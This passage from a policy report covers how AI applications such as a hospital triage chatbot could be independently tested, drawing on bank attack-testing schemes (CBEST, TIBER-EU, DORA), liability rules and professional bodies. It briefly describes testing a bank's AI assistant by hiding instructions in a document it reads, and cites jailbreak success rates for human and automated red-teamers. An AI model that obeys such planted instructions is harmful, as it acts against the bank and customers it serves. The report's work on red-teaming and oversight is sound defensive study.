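Monitoring in use can find failures that testing before launch misses. A chatbot with a 0.1% failure rate would have about a 74% chance of passing a 300-case test without a single failure, but would fail about 1,000 times in a million conversations. The hospital could look each week for patients who were told to stay at home and came to the emergency department within two days. Some of them will have become ill later even though the advice was sound, so clinicians would have to read the conversations. They should also read a random sample of the rest,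 because some patients will have gone to another hospital or died at home.

Companies need a way to challenge mistakes, such as a test that uses the wrong scoring rule. One test in effect did this when it counted "see a doctor today" as a failure for asthma. Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk for the company. For applications, the most useful safeguard would be to give the company the failed conversations and the scoring rule, once they are no longer needed for secret retests, so it can try to reproduce the result. An urgent restriction should normally stay in force during the appeal, because a company can be compensated for a month's sales lost through a regulator's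 error, if the law provides for it, but compensation can't undo a patient's death.

### Should a pass reduce liability?

Developers would like passing a test to protect them in court, and there are decent reasons to give them some protection. Testing is expensive, and a company that pays for a hard test and fixes the problems it finds deserves better treatment than one that never tested. Protection would also make insurance cheaper and might persuade companies to commission tests that no law requires.

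American law gives some medical device makers strong protection from injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state injury claims over devices that the Food and Drug Administration has approved after its full review. In 1996, the court had allowed such claims over devices that reached the market through a quicker review for products similar to existing ones. The court noted that the full review took an average of about 1,200 hours and the quicker one about 20. The protection therefore at least depended on how thorough the review was. Most tests of AI applications today are closer to the 20-hour review, and they usually aren't run by a government agency with no stake in the sale.

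Under the 3/*n* rule, even a chatbot that passed all 300 emergencies in a test could still miss one in 200 after launch. A complete shield from liability would leave the people harmed by those failures to bear the harm from a product that others profit from. It would also weaken the company's reason to act on failures that appear after launch, and give it a strong reason to look for a lenient tester.

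The answer also depends on what the patient has to prove. In a negligence case, the patient must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a good test is relevant evidence that it did take care. Under strict product liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective, and the company's care is mostly irrelevant. Passing the test might help to show that the chatbot met reasonable expectations, but it can't show that the advice to this patient was sound.

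California's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive is therefore close to right, provided courts look at what the audit covered. They should treat a pass as evidence only about the version, kind of failure and kind of patient the tester examined. They should give it more weight if someone other than the company chose the tester, and none if the company withheld records or ignored later warnings.

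A discount for companies that test honestly and report their own failures is better applied to fines, because a lower fine does not reduce the compensation an injured patient can claim. Article 101 already requires the Commission to take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A similar allowance for companies that publish unfavourable test results would reward the behaviour a regulator most needs, since a developer usually learns of a failure first.

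## What do supervised attack tests of banks show?

Since 2014, hired attackers have tried to break into banks' live systems under CBEST, a scheme run by the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA. The regulators then agree with each bank what it must repair. CBEST is the fullest working example of regulators sharing red-teaming with an industry body, in this case CREST, whose members are cyber-security companies. The tests target a bank's computers, staff and procedures, so CBEST is a better guide to organising AI tests than to running them.

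### A CBEST test from start to finish

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* lists three ways a firm can enter the scheme. The regulators can select it as part of routine supervision, they can ask for a test after an incident, or the firm can volunteer if the regulators agree. A selected firm has 40 working days from the regulator's letter to get in touch and start.

The firm then forms a control group of a few senior people who manage the test. They are the only staff who know about it, so the security team has to respond as it would to a real attack. The control group can halt the test at any time if a system looks likely to break.

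Next, the regulator and the control group set the scope. The regulator names the services that matter most, such as processing payments, and the control group proposes the systems that support them. Together they agree what the attackers should try to do to each system. The bank then hires a threat intelligence provider, which works out who would plausibly attack the bank and what an outsider could learn about it, and writes scenarios based on real attacks. The bank also hires a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, to carry out the scenarios. The regulator comments on the scenarios at a three-hour workshop, and the provider must address those comments before finalising its reports.

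The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about 14 weeks for planning, carrying out and reviewing the attack. Testers try to capture "flags", agreed targets that show how far they got. Real criminals may have months to prepare, so testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up", such as a working password, and carry on from the next stage. Their report must record the help. The regulator usually gets weekly updates.

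Afterwards the testers interview the security team, score how well it detected and handled the attack, and say what they think they could have done with more time. The regulator gets the report without staff names or technical details such as server names, because a thief could use them against the bank.

CBEST has no pass mark. The bank drafts a repair plan on the regulator's template, meets the regulator to agree on changes, and supervisors then track the repairs for six to 12 months or longer. The average project takes nine to 12 months, not counting the repairs.

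As in most skilled-person reviews, the firm under test picks the tester, who therefore has the usual reason to be lenient. To counter this, CBEST requires the firm's contracts to let the regulator see every draft as well as the final report, so the regulator can check whether a serious finding was toned down between versions. Testers must also tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left weak systems out of the scope, warned its security team about the test or pressed them for a good result. These rules raise *d*, the chance of detection in the formula for softened reports, without the expense of a second attack. They work less well against a tester who doesn't try hard, because no second team attacks the same bank to see what the first one missed.

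The regulators have also begun pressing banks to change testers between assessments. In the *2025 CBEST Thematic*, the Bank of England's annual summary of findings, they say they will look more closely at banks that keep the same tester. They say rotation brings fresh methods and reduces dependence on a single provider. It should also make testers more honest, since a tester who expects to be replaced gains less by pleasing the client.

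### What CREST contributes

According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*, CREST helped the authorities develop CBEST, the first scheme of its kind led by a central bank. Testing companies must be CREST members and follow its enforceable code of conduct. If a bank suspects that a tester has manipulated the results, it must report this to CREST, which investigates.

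CREST also examines individuals. It has separate qualifications for threat intelligence managers, managers of simulated attacks, and the specialists who carry out the attacks. Testing companies must employ people with these qualifications, and those people sign off every major piece of work.

The Bank of England reviewed CREST's procedures for accrediting companies, assessed its exams and added its own requirements for finance. A company needs both CREST membership and the Bank's accreditation for CBEST. However, the Bank's guide also calls CREST the scheme's "accreditation body", which makes the division between their roles less clear.

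CREST disciplines its own members and, like any membership body, may hesitate to expel a large one. This is less of a risk for the regulators than if they relied on certificates alone, because they watch the testers at work in every assessment.

CBEST splits the eight tasks of independent testing like this:

| Task | Who does it in CBEST |
|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The regulators, who also agree the attackers' targets with the bank |
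| Choosing the tester | The bank, from an approved list |
| Paying | The bank |
| Granting access | The bank, within the agreed scope |
| Running the test | Accredited private companies |
| Publishing | The regulators, once a year and without names |
| Deciding what follows | The bank drafts a repair plan, and the regulator agrees and tracks it |
| Checking the tester | The regulator during the test, and CREST after a complaint |

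### The European version

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. According to an unsigned website, doratlpt.pages.dev, it was explicitly modelled on CBEST and more than 100 tests were run over the next six years. Adoption was voluntary, and countries ran their own versions, such as TIBER-NL in the Netherlands. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) also lets countries use it outside finance, for example to test telecoms companies.

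The European Union then made such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. These firms must test their live systems at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which cover systemically important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, the largest exchanges and insurers, and the clearing houses and depositories that other firms depend on. An authority can excuse a firm whose risk doesn't justify a test, or add one that isn't on the list. The authority therefore decides which firms must be tested, whereas New York's hiring law in effect lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

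The attack itself must last at least 12 weeks and use at least three scenarios. One scenario can be an invented attack of a kind that may become common, but the rest must be based on intelligence about real threats.

Large banks that the ECB supervises directly must use external testers. Other firms can use their own staff if the authority approves, but they need external testers for every third test. The threat intelligence provider must always be external. The ECB prefers external testers because internal testers already know what the bank can detect and may be less open about what they find.

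Under DORA, an external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, five references, and insurance that covers its own misconduct. DORA accepts either certification or adherence to a formal code of conduct, so it has no single compulsory exam like CREST's. The authority can veto a tester before the firm signs the contract.

In exceptional cases, a firm that can't find a team with the required experience may hire a less qualified one, if it takes steps to manage the extra risk. This is a better rule than the exemption in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, because the test still happens.

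After the test, the authority issues an attestation that the firm carried it out properly. The attestation doesn't depend on how well the defences held up, so a bank whose defences failed can still get one. The authority can refuse it if the bank warned its security team. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB can also stop a test that breaks the rules and order a new one. Separating the quality of the test from its result is a good idea for AI too, because buyers may read a certificate that says only "tested" as meaning "safe".

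The attestation also lets authorities in other EU countries rely on the same test, so a bank that operates in five countries doesn't have to go through five tests. One authority leads the test, and the others have 20 working days to ask to observe or to send someone to take part. The lead authority can limit how many do. Observers still receive the scope, the summary of findings and the repair plan.

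The Commission strongly encourages authorities to ensure that officials overseeing a test do not also supervise the firm during it, partly because the test is meant to help the firm learn. At the largest banks, the usual supervisors assess the results and the repair plan afterwards. A bank therefore has some freedom to be candid during the test, but it can't withhold the findings from its supervisor.

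### What the published findings say

The 2025 summary covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and firms that run financial market infrastructure. Testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were mundane: staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, some helpdesks barely checked who was calling, and poorly tuned monitoring missed attacks in their early stages. An ordinary audit could easily miss such faults, because a bank can have a good password policy that its staff don't follow.

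It is hard to say whether 469 is a lot, because the regulators don't publish how many tactics the testers tried, and one badly defended firm could account for a large share. Comparing years is also risky. In 2025, firms rated the day-to-day running of threat intelligence as their strongest area, but Finadium's headline about the previous cycle was *UK regulators report weakness in cyber threat intelligence operations*. Firms may have improved, or the regulators may have tested different ones. The scores also begin as self-assessments, although the outside provider is supposed to challenge them.

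The same basic faults keep appearing. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) stressed basic cyber hygiene, and two years later the regulators were still finding weak passwords and unpatched systems. The two groups of firms may hardly overlap, so these findings don't show that repairs failed. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to combine them with continuous automated checks.

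There is no evidence comparable to Gujarat's that the tests make banks safer. Individual results are confidential, and the published findings don't compare tested firms with similar untested ones. Counting later breaches would mislead, because regulators choose firms that are especially important or have already had an incident.

The regulators could learn more without naming any firms. They could publish how many repairs firms finished on time and how often a weakness reappeared at a firm's next test. They could also draw lots to decide which firms are tested first, then give the firms still waiting a short, cheap test for comparison. With 13 assessments a year, this comparison would take a long time to give a clear answer. STAR-FS, a related scheme that the regulators introduced in 2024 for a wider range of firms, might provide more tests to compare.

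### Tests of banks' own AI systems

DORA already requires attack tests to cover the technology that supports a firm's critical functions, which would include an AI system that screens a bank's payments for fraud. But testers would try to steal, corrupt or disable that system, and this wouldn't show whether it wrongly blocks honest customers.

The 2025 CBEST summary describes AI as increasing firms' exposure and as a tool attackers can use to write convincing phishing messages. None of the published findings concern the behaviour of a bank's own AI. The EU's rule on invented scenarios allows testers to examine that behaviour. For example, they could hide instructions in a document that a bank's AI assistant will read, and see whether it follows them.

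British authorities have also looked at banks' AI outside CBEST, through methods that don't involve a covert attack. In 2025 the FCA started AI Live Testing, in which volunteer firms try out AI applications with the regulator's support. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests to examine how financial firms would cope with a shock caused by AI.

### What would work for a triage chatbot

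The control group may be the most useful feature to copy. If two or three senior people at a hospital know about a test of its live chatbot, they could intercept the alert from a fake emergency before it diverts a nurse, or stop the test, while the nurses and the software company behave as usual. Flags would also help, because testers, the hospital and the regulator can agree beforehand on a target such as "Get the chatbot to tell someone with severe asthma to wait until morning", which leaves less to argue about afterwards.

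A health regulator could also choose which hospitals to test, agree a repair plan with each one and track it, but it would often have less power than a bank's supervisor. A bank can't easily refuse a test, because the authority that asks for it also oversees the rest of its business. A hospital regulator may have little power over the company that built the chatbot, and the maker of a hiring tool may have no comparable supervisor.

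A bank can also list its critical systems and is responsible for all of them, including those it has outsourced, whereas responsibility for the chatbot is split between the hospital, the software company and the model's developer. DORA partly addresses this problem by allowing, in some cases, several financial firms that depend on the same technology supplier to share a single "pooled" test of it. One firm directs the test, and it counts for all of them. Hospitals that use the same chatbot could also share a test, and each could then check its own settings and referral rules.

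Bank testers imitate criminals, but most of the danger to a triage patient comes from a frightened person leaving out or playing down an important symptom. The equivalent of threat intelligence would therefore be complaints, near misses and records of real conversations. The person turning these into scenarios would need clinical knowledge as well as skill at breaking software.

CREST could write its exams because penetration testing was already well established. Testers broadly agree on what it means to take over an administrator's account, and the basic methods change slowly enough to teach. AI red-teamers agree on less, and an exam for them could soon be testing tricks that no longer work. Until that changes, a regulator could rely more on references and on watching testers at work, though a rule as strict as the EU's, which requires five references, might leave it very few teams to choose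 from.

The timetable would need to be much shorter for AI systems. A bank's defences change within three years, but a software company might update its chatbot several times during one nine-month assessment. A full attack test would probably make sense only at launch and after major changes, as with full trials on patients.

Secrecy is the feature that needs the most adjustment. Publishing a bank's weaknesses would help thieves, but telling patients that a chatbot misses asthma attacks helps them protect themselves. If the chatbot stays in use while the company repairs it, the hospital should warn patients at once. The main things worth keeping confidential are secret test questions, patients' information, and any trick that would still work against other hospitals' chatbots.

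## What can professional bodies contribute?

Medical and legal bodies know the fields that many AI applications are entering. They can write realistic test cases, decide how much error is tolerable, collect reports of failures and make rules for how their members use the tools. AI auditors are also trying to organise their own profession, which could set entry requirements for testers and expel bad ones. So far, professional bodies have published a lot of guidance on AI but tested few products.

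### What experts add to a test

Tests of legal research tools show why a tester needs to know the field. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the academics Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to commercial AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Some of these answers would have fooled almost anyone without legal training. One tool explained a standard in abortion law using a real case that the US Supreme Court had since overruled, and a lawyer who relied on that answer could have lost the argument. The tools date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

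At a medical red-teaming event, clinicians and engineers wrote difficult prompts together. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) reports that reviewers judged 20.1% of 1,504 responses inappropriate. Red-teaming results don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, and the study had no comparison group of laypeople, so it can't show how much the clinicians added.

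Studies comparing human and automated red-teamers have produced conflicting results. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), human red-teamers got past defences more than 70% of the time, while automated attacks on the same defences had succeeded less than 10% of the time. The humans could spread an attack over several messages and the automated attacks used only one, which may explain much of the gap. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), from a company that sells red-teaming tools, examined 30 security challenges and found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Both studies measured skill at breaking safeguards, where success is fairly easy to recognise. With a triage chatbot, a clinician first has to decide which answers are dangerous.

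Clinicians can disagree about what makes a good chatbot answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), three psychiatrists scored chatbot answers using the same instructions. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and they disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists had coherent but different ideas of good care. One might want the chatbot to send the person to emergency help at once, while another might want it to keep them talking. Averaging their scores would hide that disagreement. Legal answers seem easier to grade, since Magesh and colleagues' graders agreed about 85% of the time.

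A tester can hire experts without involving a professional body. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians to help build HealthBench, its 2025 set of 5,000 test conversations about health. But a developer that hires its own doctors chooses which ones, and can decide what to do when they disagree. A medical college could publish a standard for the cases where its members broadly agree and list the ones where they don't. Its members also see what happens to patients after a product goes on sale.

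### Radiologists and AI in daily use

The American College of Radiology, a US professional association, has built a system for collecting that kind of evidence. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* announces a formal statement of good practice, approved by its council in 2026, and describes a registry called Assess-AI. The registry covers 12 uses of AI, such as finding bleeding in the brain or a collapsed lung. It works in five steps:

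1. A hospital sends the registry the AI tool's results, the radiologists' reports with patients' identities removed, and details of the scans.
2. A language model reads each report and extracts what the radiologist found.
3. The registry calculates concordance, which is how often the tool and the report agree.
4. The hospital sees how its figures change over time and how they compare with those of other hospitals using AI for the same purpose.
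5. Someone at the hospital opens the cases where the tool and the radiologist disagreed, to find out why.

Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, describe how this could show that a tool got worse after a scanner's software changed. Two of them work for the College and the third holds a senior post in it. Their examples are illustrations, so they aren't evidence that the registry has made patients safer.

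They also point out that a tool may raise more false alarms at a hospital where the condition is rarer than it was in the maker's study. The relevant measure is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right:

**positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)**

Suppose a tool catches 90% of brain bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of scans without one (invented figures). At a hospital where 10% of scans show a bleed, 1,000 scans produce 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 67% of alarms are correct. At a hospital where only 2% show a bleed, the same tool produces 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% are correct, and radiologists may start to ignore it. A national pass mark would not account for this difference, so someone who knows the local patients has to decide whether the tool is useful there.

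Concordance is easy to misread for a similar reason. At the second hospital, the tool would agree with perfectly accurate reports on about 95% of scans, while a broken tool that never raised an alarm would agree on 98%. The College's reports show concordance alongside how common a finding is, which should reveal such a tool. A harder problem is that a radiologist who sees the AI result first may copy its mistake, which the registry would then count as agreement. Hospitals could check for this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI result.

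The College also runs ARCH-AI, a scheme that recognises hospitals and clinics for using AI responsibly. Sites must join the registry and attest that they have a governance group, keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each tool locally before using it and monitor it afterwards. This is closer to a signed declaration than to an audit, and Coombs and colleagues describe the criteria as deliberately not prescriptive. Radiology Business's *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined. The scheme's main value may be getting sites to send data to the registry.

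A similar registry for triage chatbots could compare each recommendation with what a nurse or doctor decided later the same day. It would be harder to build because a chatbot user who stays at home may leave no record, whereas radiologists write a report on every scan.

### The plan for a national network of laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and medical societies, tried to organise product testing on a much larger scale. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to test health AI tools before hospitals bought them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, envisaged about 30 labs and said at least 32 companies were interested in taking part. The Biden administration promoted the idea,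 partly because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was short of staff.

Critics objected to who would run the laboratories. CHAI's chair, John Halamka, expected major universities to host them, but Julie Yoo, an investor quoted by Reader (2024), pointed out that some of the proposed reviewers ran programmes to develop their own AI products. They might therefore be testing their competitors' products. A start-up group, the AI Healthcare Working Group (2024), complained that some of the country's largest holders of health data were leading CHAI. Four Republican members of Congress asked the health department to withdraw its support, according to Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

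CHAI also hadn't settled how the laboratories would work. At a meeting in October 2024, about 80 people from its member organisations were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Anderson was telling reporters at the time that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. Accounts of the network's progress differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* states that CHAI certified two laboratories, whereas Fierce Healthcare describes the network as scrapped.

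Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea had been a misstep because hospitals cared more about monitoring the tools they already used. One well-resourced hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. CHAI began recommending companies that help hospitals manage their AI, which is useful but doesn't give buyers an independent test.

In an October 2025 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA head Marty Makary accused CHAI's backers of regulatory capture. They compared the arrangement to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety and wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI the power to regulate start-ups. That overstates CHAI's role, and O'Neill himself stressed to Politico that it had no regulatory authority, as Becker's Hospital Review reported.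 But their concern about companies overseeing a market they profit from is reasonable. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the article. By Anderson's account, the laboratory plan had collapsed early in 2025, so the article can't have caused the collapse.

Smaller testing projects have continued. In May 2025 CHAI announced that the company BeeKeeper AI would test different vendors' heart-failure tools on patient data from two medical schools, in a secure environment. Fierce Healthcare reported that the American Heart Association was working on a laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease. A body that tests one kind of tool for one specialty has fewer disagreements to settle before it starts. Cardiologists, for example, already have ways to measure whether a prediction came true.

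### Certifying the hospital

CHAI partnered on governance with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The Joint Commission (2025) announced that the two would write guidance and develop a certification programme. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they would check it on a sample resembling the hospital's own patients. It also advises hospitals to check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. The guidance states that it is not meant to validate the tools themselves.

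The voluntary certification launched in June 2026. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it covers governance, data, bias, monitoring and training, but not individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health network, says in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it was the first to earn the certification. Certification is therefore not evidence that a hospital's triage chatbot gives good advice, though a certified hospital should be more likely to notice if the chatbot misses asthma attacks.

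The best idea in the guidance is confidential reporting of AI safety events to an independent organisation, which would share the lessons without naming the hospital. If 50 hospitals each see one missed asthma attack a year, each may treat it as bad luck, but someone who sees all 50 reports would suspect the chatbot. For this to work, the reports have to identify the product and its version. The scheme is voluntary, so a low number of reports could mean that a product is safe or that busy staff didn't report its failures.

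### Lawyers, psychologists and rules for members

Legal bodies have mostly told lawyers to check AI output themselves. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties, such as competence and confidentiality, to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers who use AI to summarise a large set of contracts don't necessarily have to read every contract if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

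The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts are enough to check. By the 3/*n* rule, a lawyer who checks 30 summaries and finds no mistakes can rule out only an error rate above about 10%. To lower that bound to 1%, the lawyer would have to check 300. Few lawyers working alone will do that, but a bar association could do it once and give the result to all its members. This is a strong argument for professional bodies to commission tests.

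Guidance also fails when members ignore it. The Law Society and the Bar Council, which represent solicitors and barristers in England and Wales, had published advice on generative AI before the High Court dealt with two cases of false citations in June 2025. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges said guidance alone was insufficient and referred lawyers in both cases to their professional regulators. Those regulators can discipline a lawyer who files invented cases, which gives lawyers a good reason to check their citations, but they can't make the software company fix the tool.

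The Solicitors Regulation Authority has more influence when an AI product is itself a law firm. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. The firm's system needs the client's approval for each step and can't propose case law. Named solicitors are responsible for what it does. The regulator's announcement described these safeguards but gave no test results. Few products will come under a professional regulator this way, because most companies sell software to professionals rather than joining the profession.

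Private testers have done some of the testing that legal professional bodies have not. In February 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of legal AI tools. Law firms supplied questions, and human lawyers provided answers as a baseline. LexisNexis withdrew its tool before publication, and nobody had the power to require it to remain in the comparison.

In early 2025 the American Psychological Association urged the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate chatbots that posed as therapists. That September the FTC demanded information from seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. The association may have contributed to this, but parents, journalists and politicians were also pressing for action. In November the association published a health advisory warning about the use of chatbots for mental health care.

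British health regulators are still working on common rules for how professionals use AI. In September 2026, ten health and social care regulators and 28 voluntary registers set out plans for shared principles in the Professional Standards Authority's *Joint Statement of Intent*. Under such principles, a nurse and a doctor looking at the same chatbot recommendation would at least have similar duties.

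| Body | Work on AI | Did this work include testing products? |
|---|---|---|
| American College of Radiology | Practice standard, recognition scheme, registry | Monitors tools in use; sites run their own tests before deployment |
| CHAI | Guidance, plan for laboratories | A partner company was to test heart-failure tools |
| Joint Commission | Guidance, certification of hospitals | No |
| American Heart Association | Laboratory for heart-disease AI | In preparation in early 2026 |
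| American Psychological Association | Request to the FTC, public advisory | No |
| American Bar Association | Ethics opinion | No |
| Law Society and Bar Council | Guidance for members | No |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | Authorisation of an AI law firm | Reviewed safeguards; announced no test results |

### A profession of AI auditors

Britain has the most developed plan for turning AI auditing into a profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in its September 2025 roadmap. Some training certificates already existed, but the department found their quality hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by the national accreditation service, UKAS, had issued any of them. It considered three ways to raise standards:

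| What to approve | What a buyer would learn | The department's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Individual auditors | This person has the right skills | Training and a clear definition of the job don't exist yet |
| A method, such as a bias audit | This firm's procedure follows a standard | Methods are still changing, and approval could make them look more settled than they are |
| Whole firms | This firm is competent and impartial | Firms do such different work that one set of requirements is hard to write |

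The department chose to start with the people who do assurance work. It wanted a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills auditors need, and a list of the information they need from clients. Certification or a register would come later, probably beginning with auditors, because auditing is more mature than other assurance work.

The consortium launched in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing, for an initial term of one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists eight founding members, including UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. Keir Starmer's government wrote the roadmap, and Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer as prime minister. The programme relies on voluntary work rather than a statute, so a new government could easily let it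 lapse.

Progress has been slow. In September 2026, the trade association techUK described the code and the skills framework as still under way. techUK's *One year on* also lists among the sector's problems the lack of a professional body to set and uphold standards. The department had promised to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026, but in its September agenda techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common ways of measuring how AI systems perform. The centre's work may matter more than the code of ethics, because auditors who act ethically still need reliable tests.

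Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 practitioners and experts about what a profession of AI auditors would need. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that a team is more likely than one person to have all three. They disagreed about who should certify auditors, and many suggested their own organisation. The sample is small and the interviewees have a stake in the answer, but their disagreement suggests that a government will have to choose who certifies auditors.

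The interviewees also gave reasons to doubt certificates. Experienced auditors may not bother to get one, so a certificate could mark its holder as a beginner. A general certificate may also lead its holder to take on work in a field they don't understand. For example, an auditor who knows how to measure bias in hiring software could approve a triage chatbot without recognising the signs of severe asthma. One interviewee complained that a company could satisfy parts of the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard with either very little effort or an enormous amount.

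Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks within a certification scheme. An auditor might take a general course first and then qualify in health or finance. This should help with the problem of specialist knowledge, provided that doctors or bankers help write the specialist exams. The tracks would also need frequent revision. One interviewee estimated that 80% of the work of evaluating AI agents doesn't overlap with evaluating earlier generative models.

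Qualified auditors can still have reasons to write lenient reports, and Gujarat's auditors did so even though they requalified regularly. Certification would help more if the professional body investigated complaints, inspected some of its members' reports and could expel members. CREST does some of this for the companies that test banks, but a bank supervisor also watches each test. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed also wanted regulators to act against auditors who break professional rules.

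The public may also read too much into certificates. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before going on sale. If a firm advertises that "certified professionals" checked its chatbot, many people will probably assume that the chatbot itself has passed an official test.

### Power, money and members' interests

A professional body can't order a software company to hand over records, repair a product or withdraw it, but its members can refuse to buy, which may be nearly as effective if enough of them act together. The 965 facilities in the radiologists' scheme could require vendors by contract to disclose updates and supply data for the registry. This works less well for chatbots that patients download themselves, because no professional makes the purchase.

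A government regulator can also use a profession's standards to judge an AI product. In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A published bar association standard for such tests would have made it much clearer what evidence the company needed.

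Money can compromise professional bodies as well as private testers. Fierce Healthcare reports that some start-ups had revenue-sharing arrangements with CHAI, and that hospital systems, including ones that develop AI, had pledged it $1.25 million. The American College of Radiology's *Interest Form* offers a free first year of Assess-AI to organisations that join ARCH-AI, so the College has a reason to want many members and may be reluctant to turn hospitals away. The Engineering Council's *Industry news* reports that BCS wants professional registration to be essential for all public-sector technology jobs. That might raise standards, but it would also bring more business to the bodies that register people. The programmes can still be worthwhile, but these interests are a good reason for professional bodies to publish their sources of income and to keep anyone who sells memberships or services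 away from decisions about test results.

Professionals may also want to protect their work from competition. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop selling cheaper teeth-whitening services. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people in the market it regulates is not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it. Lawyers could similarly keep out AI tools by setting an accuracy standard that no tool can meet. A useful safeguard is to give human professionals the same test, as Vals AI did. If lawyers get 10% of answers wrong, a rule that bans any tool with a 5% error rate needs another justification.

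A college that has spent years promoting AI to its members may have the opposite bias and not want to announce that a popular tool is failing. Someone outside the college should therefore have access to the registry's data and be free to publish an analysis of it.

Few professional bodies have the technical staff to run tests. The American College of Radiology has its own Data Science Institute, but a small medical college may have nobody who can set up a secure test of a language model. Such a college could share the work with a testing firm. For example, asthma specialists could write 300 cases, agree which answers are dangerous and mark the difficult transcripts, while the firm runs the chatbot. The specialists could then check a sample of the firm's scores. Small colleges could also share a technical team, since most of the software for running such tests would be the same.

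Many harms also fall between professions. If a chatbot advises someone with chest pain, depression and rent arrears, a cardiologist, a psychologist and a housing lawyer might each find their own part of the advice acceptable, even if the advice as a whole is harmful. Common principles like those the British health regulators plan would help within health care, but they wouldn't cover the housing advice. Someone responsible for the whole product has to bring the experts together and test complete conversations.

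Patients and clients seldom have much say in this work. The consortium's founding members include no patient, consumer or workers' organisation, although the Ada Lovelace Institute has studied what the public wants from AI. Industry has its own advisory group, led by techUK. The imbalance matters most when a body decides how much error to accept. A triage chatbot that is too cautious crowds emergency waiting rooms, but one that isn't cautious enough may leave a patient to die at home. Doctors can estimate how often each will happen, but choosing between these risks isn't a purely medical decision, so the panel that makes it should include patients, such as people with asthma.

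## How can a regulator share the work and still answer for it?

If an accredited tester passes a triage chatbot that then tells people with severe asthma to wait until morning, the public will rightly blame the regulator as well as the tester. For decades, US regulators have let other organisations do part of their safety work on hospitals, aircraft and medical devices. The hospital record is the most informative because the government used to send a second team to see what the first had missed.

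### Hospital inspections under Medicare

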